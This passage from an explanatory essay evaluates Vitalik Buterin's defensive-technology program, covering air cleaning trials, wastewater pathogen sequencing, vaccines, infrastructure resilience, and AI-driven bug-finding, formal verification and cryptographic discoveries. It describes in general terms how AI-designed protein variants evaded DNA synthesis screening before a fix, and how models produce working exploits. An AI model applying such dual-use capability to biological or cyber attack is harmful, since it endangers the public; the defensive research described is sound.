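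The most dramatic result from a real building rests on some of the weakest evidence. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026) followed 635 residents of 12 Danish care homes for six months in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had far-UVC lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms. Hospital-treated infections were 88% lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms. They were 31% lower in the home that also had lamps in bedrooms, with a confidence interval ranging from a large reduction to a doubling.

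Extra lamps are unlikely to make far-UVC less effective. Each group had only one home, and the homes weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them could explain the results. The home with the best result also cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. The infection count included urinary tract infections, which cleaner air would do little to prevent. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and want a randomized trial.

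A better-designed trial, in South Australia, used conventional germicidal lamps. Shoubridge and Rogers (2026) describe it in *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care*. They paired zones within care facilities, switched the lamps on in one zone and off in the other for six weeks, and then swapped them after a two-week break. They repeated this seven times over two years. The main outcome, the infection rate within individual periods, did not differ significantly. Over the whole study, there were 12.2% fewer infections with the lamps on, which was statistically significant. The lamps were in corridors and dining rooms and couldn't protect people in their bedrooms, so 12% may understate the effect of full coverage.

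A French trial should give a clearer answer. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes how the organizers installed 848 devices in 12 nursing homes and fitted some with internal filters that block the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents can tell which devices are working. Until trials like this one report results, the case for clean air as a pandemic defense depends more on physics than on trial evidence.

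### Early detection

Cleaner air helps even if nobody knows that an outbreak has begun, but people need a warning to know when to use tests, masks and vaccines. Testing wastewater can provide one because infected people shed viruses into it whether or not they see a doctor. The Center for Health Security's *Genomic surveillance* (2026) describes methods ranging from PCR to metagenomic sequencing. PCR detects specific known pathogens and has historically been cheaper. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample and can potentially detect a previously unknown virus.

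Targeted monitoring of wastewater is already routine in the United States. The national surveillance system made some of the first detections of the Omicron variants of Covid in 2021, according to *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024*. Broad sequencing is newer. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes CASPER, a network that collected 1,206 samples over two years from 27 sites serving 13 million people. It reads about a billion pairs of genetic fragments per sample because human viruses are a tiny part of sewage. Its data followed the trends that other kinds of testing showed for Covid, influenza A and RSV, another common respiratory virus.

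Measles has provided a practical test. SecureBio Detection (2026), one of the partners in CASPER, reports that the network's first measles detection came from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and that it had detected measles 21 times by March. Lungfish (2026), another sequencing project, found measles in two states before anyone had reported a case to the health authorities. A new virus would be harder to recognize than measles, which is already in the reference databases, and SecureBio does not know how many measles cases the network missed.

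Speed also matters. The network's fastest warning came seven days after sampling. If each infected person infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, cases grow more than fourfold in that time. SecureBio thinks it can cut this delay to five days and, with a lot of investment, eventually to three.

A larger system would be inexpensive by government standards. *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* (Grimm) proposes spending up to $100 million a year in the United States. About $44 million of that would pay for nasal swabs from travelers at 20 airports, which Grimm's simulations suggest would reveal a new respiratory virus before it had infected 0.015% of air travelers. A RAND modeling study, *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026), compared environmental sampling with wearable sensors and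 symptom monitoring. Environmental sampling detected outbreaks fastest, but it lost this advantage for highly transmissible diseases, which are the ones a defender would most like to catch early.

AI does more here than anywhere else in the chain, because people can't read billions of genetic fragments. In early 2025 SecureBio's project, then called the Nucleic Acid Observatory, announced that collaborators had trained METAGENE-1, a specialized model for spotting anomalies in short genetic fragments from wastewater. SecureBio now gives the fragments that its software has flagged to general-purpose frontier models, along with a search tool and criteria, and this has cut human review by about 80%. SecureBio gives no figure for how many real warnings the models dismiss, which is what a health department would most want to know.

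Grimm expects a mixture of narrow models and agents. In his scenario, one narrow model picks out unusual fragments and another predicts the shape of the proteins they encode. The predicted shape could reveal that a sequence matching nothing in the databases makes a protein much like the one influenza uses to enter cells. An agent investigates further and passes the most worrying cases to a person.

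Another kind of early warning relies on news reports and social media. EPIWATCH, a system from the University of New South Wales, searches public sources in many languages for signs of disease. Buterin lists it among the projects that his Balvi fund has supported. *Global Epidemiology of Outbreaks of Unknown Cause Identified by Open-Source Intelligence, 2020–2022* (Honeyman, Gurdasani and colleagues, 2025) counts 310 outbreaks found through EPIWATCH that had no known cause at the time. Only about 14% of them later had a reported cause. In August 2022 the system picked up reports of a pneumonia cluster in Argentina about a week before the provincial health ministry notified the World Health Organization (WHO). The cause turned out to be Legionella, the bacterium behind Legionnaires' disease.

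Those cases show that the approach can give early warning, but not how often it raises false alarms, which people need to know to judge how much attention an alert deserves. *Artificial intelligence in early warning systems for infectious disease surveillance* notes that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from people's searches, sometimes matched noise instead of real illness.

Open-source monitoring suits d/acc because it doesn't require a government to admit it has a problem. Raina MacIntyre, who co-wrote the EPIWATCH study, made this argument at Devcon. In *Dark winter*, MacIntyre (2024) says that denial and cover-up recur in the history of unnatural epidemics, and that open sources can give early warning of them. But the method needs local journalists who are free to report, and some outbreaks happen where there are none.

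*Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced public health surveillance* reports that EPIWATCH began with narrow language-processing tools and now also uses custom language models built on OpenAI's technology. It therefore combines narrow and general AI. *Public health round-up* reports that WHO has added AI to its own open-source system, which more than 110 member states use. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre is more cautious. Its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) describes exploratory research in which AI brought scattered outbreak reports together faster than manual review, but it advises against using such tools in real surveillance without human oversight.

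A warning is useful only if someone acts on it. The Center for Health Security (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which wastewater from three large American cities contains a sequence 15% different from known influenza strains, and an AI system flags it as a possible new threat within 24 hours. Someone must then decide whether the sequence is laboratory contamination or the next pandemic, and what level of evidence should trigger which response. Better sequencing won't settle these questions, and neither Buterin essay says who should decide them.

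### Tests and masks

Once people know about a virus, they can test whether they have it. Rapid antigen tests detect the virus's proteins, while molecular tests such as PCR detect its genetic material and are more sensitive. Neither requires AI. Balvi has funded work on very cheap molecular tests.

*Respiratory Outbreak Mitigation With Point-of-Care Testing in Long-Term Care* (Kandel, Oriotis and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of fast molecular testing in 20 Toronto nursing homes. Some homes received a desktop PCR machine that returns results within 35 minutes, while the others sent samples to a laboratory. The homes with machines did not have fewer or smaller outbreaks (rate ratio 1.12, confidence interval 0.78 to 1.58). But their residents with a confirmed or suspected infection were 11 percentage points less likely to go to an emergency department, and those with influenza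 started antiviral drugs about half a day after symptoms began, rather than nearly three days after.

Staff in homes with an on-site machine also tested more than twice as often, so they found cases that the other homes missed. Those extra cases could have hidden a real reduction in outbreaks. But the observed benefit came partly from earlier treatment, which a pocket tester used by strangers in a restaurant wouldn't provide.

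Buterin's pocket tester would also be hard to update in the way he describes. In his story, a software update lets it recognize the new virus the day after scientists read the genome. But a PCR test recognizes a pathogen with physical probes, which someone has to make and deliver. A device that read genetic sequences directly could be updated by software to recognize a new target, but it would be a miniature sequencing laboratory. Until someone builds one cheaply, the tester will need a supply chain for its probes.

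Masks are the fallback when the other measures fail. They filter what the wearer breathes in and out, and a well-fitting respirator does this much better than a cloth mask. *Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest trial of masks in daily life, which randomized 600 villages in Bangladesh to test whether promoting masks helps. Free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9%. If the extra wearers account for the whole effect, each had roughly 30% less risk. This estimate is crude because masks also protect other people and most of these were surgical or cloth.

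### Getting below one

An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose a virus starts with a reproduction number of 3, meaning that each person infects three others. Air cleaning halves its spread. People then take precautions, such as wearing masks and staying home after a positive test, which are 60% effective, and 60% of people follow them. The precautions prevent 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the remaining infections and leave 64%:

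3 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.96

Only the share of people who follow the advice comes from Buterin's story. The other numbers are assumptions for the sake of illustration, and small changes to them matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| 50% of people follow the precautions | 1.05 |
| Precautions are 30% effective | 1.23 |
| The virus starts at 4 | 1.28 |
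| Air cleaning cuts spread by 25% | 1.44 |
| Air cleaning cuts spread by 12% | 1.69 |

The last row uses the South Australian figure, which is only loosely comparable because it measures a fall in infections among care home residents, not a fall in the reproduction number. Still, the trials so far don't support assuming that air cleaning would halve spread.

Even with a reproduction number of 0.96, an outbreak would end slowly. A thousand infections would lead to about 24,000 more before it died out, and with five days between rounds of infection, daily cases would take about twelve weeks to halve. The number would have to be roughly 0.56 for a thousand infections to fall to about one within Buterin's two months. Masks could bring it close to that. If they cut both what wearers breathe out and what they breathe in by 60%, and people mix at random, the 64% factor applies twice, which gives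 0.61.

But people don't mix at random. Those who ignore the advice often live and socialize with each other. In a group where nobody takes precautions, only the air cleaning helps, so the reproduction number is 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing there, whatever the average is elsewhere. Buterin hopes to avoid mandates by building protection into ordinary life, and this clustering is a good reason to spend more on cleaning the air in buildings than on testers.

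### Vaccines within a month

Partial protection is worth more if a vaccine is on the way. If a virus with a reproduction number of 3 goes through six rounds of infection in 30 days, one case leads to 729 new cases in the sixth round. Reducing spread by 12% lowers that to about 340, and halving it lowers that to about 11. Air cleaning can therefore leave far fewer people infected when the vaccine arrives, even if it can't stop the outbreak.

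In 2023 Buterin set a goal of getting targeted vaccines to people around the world within a month of the start of a pandemic. The vaccines would be open source, so anyone could check the recipe, and local facilities would make them. People could take them as a nasal spray or an inhaled mist. He named two projects that Balvi had funded. RaDVaC is a group of scientists who published a recipe for a nasal Covid vaccine in 2020 and took it themselves, but never ran a large trial to see whether it worked. PopVax is an Indian company that develops mRNA vaccines, which deliver genetic instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus.

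Designing an mRNA vaccine is already fast, because developers can keep most of the product and change the genetic instructions. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the sequence for their Covid vaccine on 13 January 2020, days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer was injected on 16 March, and American regulators authorized the vaccine on 18 December. Manufacturing and testing took up nearly all of those eleven months. The two doses were four weeks apart, which would take up almost all of Buterin's month.

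CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, aims to develop a vaccine within 100 days. To do it in 30, regulators would presumably have to approve a general method in advance and then accept a new sequence with little further testing, much as they do when manufacturers update the flu vaccine each year. That is reasonable for a small change to a familiar vaccine, but much riskier for a new family of viruses, where nobody knows which part of the virus to target. If clinics make the vaccine locally, someone also has to check that each batch matches the published recipe.

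The plan also depends on institutions that can withdraw their support. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. This supports Buterin's case for not relying on one authority, but a volunteer group with an open vaccine recipe can't easily run trials with tens of thousands of participants.

Scientists can use AI as a narrow tool to propose proteins, such as a stable piece of a virus that trains the immune system well or an antibody that blocks infection. University of Washington researchers designed the protein particle in SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine, with older software that relied mainly on physics. The vaccine worked, but South Korea did not approve it until June 2022, two and a half years after the virus's genome was published. AI mostly shortens the design stage, which was already short.

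### Protein design on both sides

A tool for designing useful proteins can also help someone design harmful ones. One barrier is that most laboratories order their DNA from specialist companies, many of which check orders against databases of dangerous sequences. This works well when a dangerous protein has a familiar sequence, but AI can propose proteins with a similar shape, and possibly the same function, whose sequences differ enough that the search may miss them.

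*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025), a study in Science led by Microsoft researchers, tested how well screening software catches AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. The team used AI tools to generate more than 70,000 digital variants of 72 such proteins and ran the sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed many of them, some far more than others. The team then worked with the developers on a fix before making the problem public. Afterward, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to still function.

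The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have functioned. If most would have failed, the original gap was less dangerous than it looks. The remaining 3% is harder to dismiss, because a patient person can try repeatedly and design tools keep improving. Screening programs will need repeated patches, like other security software.

Defenders found this flaw first and fixed much of it before publishing, as differential technology development recommends. The researchers shared the details with only a small circle, and a biosecurity organization now decides who may see the most sensitive data. Open publication would have helped attackers before the repair was ready. Screening also depends on companies refusing some orders, and it can't stop someone who finds a supplier that doesn't check. A d/acc purist might dislike both the secrecy and the companies' power to refuse orders.

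General models can also help would-be attackers with the practical knowledge they lack. Grimm cites a test of 322 difficult virology questions, written by 57 experts, on which leading models outperformed the vast majority of specialists. Clean air helps against engineered viruses just as it does against natural ones, as long as they spread through the air. It is much harder to say whether any of these defenses would stop a hostile superintelligence.

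### Power, communications and food

Resilient infrastructure, like clean air, is meant to keep people safe without anyone having to respond perfectly in an emergency. It lets a town keep its electricity, phone service and food supply when a distant system fails, and almost none of it needs AI.

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all power, and engineers didn't restore it until the next morning. Both countries have a lot of solar power, but most rooftop systems shut down when the grid does, so that they don't electrocute repair crews. To keep a house running, the owner also needs a battery and equipment that disconnects the house from the grid. A hospital or neighborhood can do the same with a microgrid, a small network that can run without the main grid. Buterin's claim that solar panels and batteries provide resilience is right only if someone pays for the extra equipment.

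His example for communications is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which kept Ukraine online after the invasion. A user needs only a dish and some electricity, so there are no local cables or towers for an enemy to destroy. Starlink is good defense, but one company runs the satellites, so control is very centralized. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had ordered a shutdown of coverage in part of southern Ukraine during a counteroffensive in 2022. Also in July 2025, a software failure took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours. A stricter version of d/acc would involve several competing networks, along with radio links that communities run themselves.

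Food matters most in the worst disasters. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine from Reduced Crop, Marine Fishery and Livestock Production due to Climate Disruption from Nuclear War Soot Injection* that more than five billion people could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. This supports Buterin's view that the explosions would cause a minority of the deaths. In the paper's model, though, people starve because soot blocks sunlight and harvests fail around the world, so better local distribution would help only if there were food to distribute. Stockpiles would help, as would foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed and microbial protein, which the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters studies.

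Buterin argues that tools for living independently of long supply chains are unlikely to be useful for offense. This is surely correct for a village water pump or a household battery, but less true of the larger-scale technologies he has in mind. SpaceX said in 2023 that it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones. Self-sufficiency also gives a country less to fear from starting a war, because it can survive being cut off. Before the First World War, German chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, which freed farmers from imported fertilizer and also let Germany keep producing explosives under blockade.

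The risk seems to grow with the size of the unit that becomes self-sufficient. A town that generates its own electricity can't invade anyone, but a great power that no longer needs trade might. Some of the benefit that Buterin attributes to the technology therefore comes from the local control he prefers.

### Forecasting storms

Weather forecasting fits the program well, although Buterin doesn't propose it in either of his main essays. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, which takes a supercomputer. Google DeepMind's cyclone model is a narrow tool trained on decades of weather records and thousands of past storms. It can produce dozens of possible paths for a storm in minutes.

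The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. Its forecasters first had DeepMind's model for that year's Atlantic season, and the model was among the most accurate at predicting storms' paths.

A more reliable forecast lets a hospital move patients, a utility position repair crews and a family leave before the roads fill. Forecasters also have an advantage over people guarding against hackers or bioweapons, because a hurricane doesn't change course in response to the forecast. The forecast doesn't depend on one company's goodwill, as long as public satellites and aircraft keep supplying observations and the center keeps its other models running.

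## How would cyber defense work, and does AI help defenders more than attackers?

Unlike a hurricane, a hacker can study a defense and look for a way around it. The cyber defenses Buterin listed in 2023 mostly limit what an intruder can reach or learn. AI has since become very good at finding the flaws that let intruders in. In 2026 Buterin emphasized formal verification much more. This method uses machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that software meets a stated specification.

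### Limiting what an intruder can reach

A sandbox runs a program in a restricted space, so that a flaw in the program doesn't expose the rest of the computer. Buterin credits web browsers with bringing sandboxes to ordinary users. A photo editor in a browser tab can't open arbitrary files, while an installed one often can.

Hardened operating systems add protections across the whole device. On desktop computers, QubesOS keeps banking, work and suspicious attachments in separate virtual machines, so malware in one can't easily read the others. On phones, GrapheneOS restricts what apps can access and makes common programming errors harder to exploit.

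Secure chips protect secrets even if an attacker takes over the rest of the device. The chip stores a key and uses it to sign messages, but never releases it. However, the chip doesn't prevent its owner from signing something they misunderstand. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the web page that showed staff what they were approving. Staff then used their own hardware devices to sign the transaction that enabled the theft.

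Hardware-based login protects people from fake websites. If someone types a password into a convincing copy of their bank's site, a thief can use that password on the real one. A hardware key signs a message that includes the address of the site requesting the login, so the real bank will reject a signature made for the fake site.

None of these defenses needs AI, and neither do zero-knowledge proofs, which protect privacy. The Schnorr protocol, a simple early example, shows how someone can prove that they know a secret without revealing it. Everyone knows two numbers, g and y = g^x, in an arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime. Only the prover knows x. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r. The checker replies with a random number c, and the prover answers with s = r + cx. The checker accepts if

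g^s = t × y^c

Someone who doesn't know x can pass only by guessing c in advance. The exchange also reveals nothing about x, because anyone could fake an identical-looking record by choosing s and c first and then computing the t that fits.

Newer systems can prove much more complicated statements. Buterin's anonymous proof of citizenship, for example, could work like this:

1. A phone reads the passport's chip, which holds the owner's details and the issuing government's digital signature.
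2. The phone produces a proof that the owner has a record with a valid signature from that government, and that the record shows the right nationality.
3. It also scrambles the record together with the name of the vote to make a one-way code. The same passport always gives the same code in one vote, but a different code in the next.
4. The voting site checks the proof against the government's public key and rejects any code it has already seen.

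The proof shows the site that a citizen has voted once, but not which citizen. The government might be able to identify voters by recomputing the codes from its own copy of the passport records, unless the designers add a secret that only the voter holds. The proof also can't show that the person holding the phone is the passport's owner.

Buterin values such proofs because weak security tends to concentrate power. Spam is so hard to stop that most email now goes through a few large providers, and new ones struggle to get their messages accepted. A site that can verify that a user is a real citizen doesn't need a big company to decide which users to trust.

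### From a flaw to a repair

These defenses reduce the damage from flaws but don't remove them. Removing a flaw takes five steps, and AI systems now attempt most of those steps.

The defender first has to find the flaw. Fuzzers, programs that feed random inputs to other software and watch for crashes, have done this automatically for decades. A language model can also read the code and work out which cases the programmer forgot. The defender then confirms the flaw by building an input that triggers it, because many suspicious lines of code are harmless. Unconfirmed reports waste maintainers' time. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid bug-reporting program in January 2026 after a flood of plausible but worthless AI-written reports.

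Defenders then write a patch, which should fix the cause rather than just block one bad input. They have to test that the input no longer causes a crash and that everything else still works, since deleting the faulty feature would also stop the crash. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the first four steps in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The organizers planted realistic flaws in widely used open-source software. Seven finalist teams built systems that had to work without human help. The systems scored points for finding a flaw, proving it with an input that triggered it, and supplying a patch that kept the program working.

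Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. No single system matched these pooled results. The average task cost about $152. The teams combined general language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. Team Atlanta, a group led from Georgia Tech, won the $4 million first prize.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

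In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that it said it had not trained specifically for hacking. Anthropic's researchers gave the model a program's source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might be vulnerable, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report with an input that triggered the flaw. People checked the serious reports before sending them to the maintainers.

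Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

Attackers can use the same skill. In a test with known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced a working attack 181 times, while Anthropic's previous best model did so twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic therefore kept the model from the general public and gave it to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated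 $4 million to open-source security groups.

Glasswing gave defenders a head start, as a differential strategy should, although a private company chose which defenders got it. The advantage was temporary. By October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) stated that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software.

Finding flaws first also helps defenders only if they can fix them fast enough. When Anthropic announced the model, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. By contrast, Mozilla's April release fixed the 271 vulnerabilities that the model had flagged in Firefox, according to *Vitalik Says AI Formal Verification Can Harden Crypto* (2026). Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, advantages that a volunteer maintaining a small library in the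 evenings doesn't have.

### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left to find, which even an excellent flaw finder can't do. Someone writes a precise statement of what the program must do, and another person or a machine writes a proof that the program always does it. A small program called a proof checker examines every step of the proof.

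Such proofs used to take too much work for almost everyone. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

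In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzz-tests important open-source software (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Each test sends random inputs to one part of a library, which shows only that the inputs tried so far didn't crash it. The team converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude, a general-purpose model, proved that no input below 64 megabytes would cause a crash. Testing could never cover all of these inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them.

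Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions a chip runs, so a compiler mistake can't invalidate the result. OpenNET (2026), a Russian software news site, reports that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 instructions. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a memory error in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured documents.

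The total is about 900 times the length of the seL4 proof, but the two aren't directly comparable. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says. Most of Claude's proofs show only that programs don't crash or misuse memory, and proofs about individual chip instructions are naturally long. Claude did prove something closer to the seL4 result for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by checking the code against the published standard for the compression format.

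Proofs suit d/acc because nobody has to trust whoever wrote them. Anyone with a proof can run the checker on it, even if only a large company had the computing power to produce the proof. Buterin also argues that users can examine a short list of statements instead of an entire program.

### What a proof leaves out

People still need to read that list carefully, because "this program never crashes" can be true of a login page that accepts every password. The October proofs would catch an error like Heartbleed, a 2014 bug that let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory, if it lay in code the proofs covered. They wouldn't catch a program that sends passwords to the wrong person.

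The proofs also cover only 239 fuzz-test entry points, about two per library, in a modeled computing environment (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Code that these tests never reach may still be faulty. The proofs concern code for RISC-V chips, while most phones, laptops and servers use ARM or x86 chips, so the guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to them, although fixes to the source code help users of every kind of chip.

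Every proof also rests on assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed proofs for SP1, a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs about programs, and listed four statements that the reviewed proofs take as true. One is that a certain memory protection feature is switched off. If any assumption contradicts itself or the others, the checker will accept a proof of anything.

Attackers can also exploit things that the specification ignores. A password checker that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first few characters are right, and an attacker who can measure the difference can guess the password one character at a time. In 2017, two Belgian computer scientists showed how to make devices using the Wi-Fi security protocol WPA2 reuse an old key, even though researchers had proved important parts of the protocol correct years earlier. The proofs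 did not model the moment when a device installs the key.

Buterin accepts most of this. His May 2026 essay on formal verification mentions partly verified code, faulty specifications and leaks where software meets hardware, according to CoinEx's *Vitalik*. He describes a proof as showing that different expressions of an intention agree, not that they match what people want.

He recommends proving the most important code correct and containing everything else. A small, secure core would handle keys and permissions, while the rest of the software would run in sandboxes with as few permissions as possible. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives similar advice. It treats widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk targets for verification and calls for plans to get people to adopt the verified versions. Conventional sandboxes therefore still matter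 a great deal, because they determine how much code needs a proof.

### When the mathematics gets weaker

A proof that software uses encryption correctly is of little use if someone can break the encryption. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest systems still in wide use, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve systems rely on a problem related to that of working backward from y to x in the Schnorr protocol.

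In early November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. One can be used to get around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk. US standards stopped allowing new signatures with keys this short after 2013, so the danger is to old equipment that nobody has updated.

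A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so governments are moving to "post-quantum" replacements. Several of the new standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, because it is hard to find the grid point closest to a given position. On 30 November Anthropic published an AI-discovered method for attacking certain lattice problems with a quantum computer.

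CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by outside cryptographers who saw the results two weeks early, explains why the attack is important in theory but harmless for now. For a lattice with a fixed number of components, each of size n, the number of steps in the attack grows roughly like n raised to a multiple of log n. This is much slower than cryptographers had expected, so making the components larger adds less security.

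If the number of steps were exactly n^(log₂ n), doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2^64 to 2^81. With exponential growth, the same doubling would raise it from 2^64 to 2^128. The real attack is vastly slower because this simplified formula leaves out enormous factors. CIRG estimates that attacking even the weakest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. It expects the attack to improve, but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical.

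CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, since a quantum computer could break the existing ones far more easily. It also recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining systems that rely on different mathematics, and designing each system to be easy to replace. The same results included some good news for defenders, because they strengthened the theoretical case for lattices without the special structure that the attack exploits, though these lattices are less efficient.

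### The December warning

On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint statement with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office. The agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They did not name the affected systems, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. They attributed the new mathematical abilities to frontier models, which are general-purpose.

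The statement probably refers to more than Anthropic's lattice results. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that the NSA referred to several companies and that its new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, read the guidance as a hint at an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used curve of this kind, was "broken".

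Cryptographers may call a curve "broken" even if nobody can carry out the attack. The best public method for breaking the curve P-256 without a quantum computer takes about 2^128 steps. A method that took 2^110 steps would be more than 200,000 times faster and would count as a break, but nobody could carry out that many steps. Until someone publishes the discovery, outsiders can't tell whether it is impractical like this or more serious. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

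Secrecy gives defenders time to prepare, but it also makes it hard to know what to prepare for. Soghoian says the people who know the details have promised not to reveal them. On 3 December, NIST (2026), the US standards body, told organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum systems and promised to reconsider how long the old ones would remain adequate. It did not say which of the old systems were at risk. While the details stay secret, ordinary users have to trust a few companies and agencies, which d/acc hopes to avoid.

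### Why Buterin expects defenders to win

*AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that Buterin had warned about lattices in October and, at the same time, advised cryptocurrency holders not to rush their money into new wallets. *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he thinks AI is unlikely to break existing systems completely, though some may need longer keys or other changes that make them slower. He expects a one-time disruption followed by stronger protection.

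Longer keys usually favor the defender. Moving from a 256-bit to a 384-bit elliptic curve makes each operation several times slower, but it increases the best public attack from 2^128 steps to 2^192. Even an attack that reduced the number of steps by a factor of a billion would leave a huge margin. This argument fails if someone finds an attack whose running time barely grows with the length of the key, and Anthropic's lattice attack is a step in that direction. Buterin's prediction therefore depends on how much undiscovered mathematics there is, which nobody knows.

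He makes a similar argument about software. When he published the May essay, he acknowledged the view that AI bug-finding would make secure code impossible, but said he had "a much more optimistic take" (EtherWorld, *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, 2026). A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, so even a better bug-finder would find none of that kind. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the same case. Galois sells formal methods, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the October proofs support it for programs of moderate size.

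The earlier toy model, in which better tools can favor attackers before they favor defenders, is consistent with this long-run optimism. But in that model the result depends on how fast people install patches, which AI has done much less to speed up.

### The patching bottleneck

A published patch helps attackers too, because they can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw. Suppose that every 30 days, half of the computers still lacking an update install it. If attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into an attack, half of the computers are safe by then. If AI lets them do it in one day, about 98% are still exposed. For half to be safe by then, half of the owners would have to install the update within a day.

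Many organizations are slow to install security fixes. Microsoft fixed the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack began. WannaCry still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, mostly because they had not installed the fix. Better AI for finding flaws would not have helped them.

Installing every update immediately isn't safe either. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying surgery. Patching may also have contributed a little to the November 2026 outages at Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA. The Associated Press reported that organizations were racing to patch flaws AI had found, and that this patching can itself cause failures. It also reported that the US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the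 NSA's outage. The companies and the government found no sign that the outages had a common cause, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

Replacing encryption is an even bigger job, because both ends of a connection have to change. A June 2026 order gives US agencies until 2035 to finish. Their most important systems have earlier deadlines: 2030 for the methods that set up shared keys and 2031 for digital signatures. Soghoian fears a repeat of the Y2K upgrade, when organizations rewrote old software before the year 2000, but this time without years of planning and testing.

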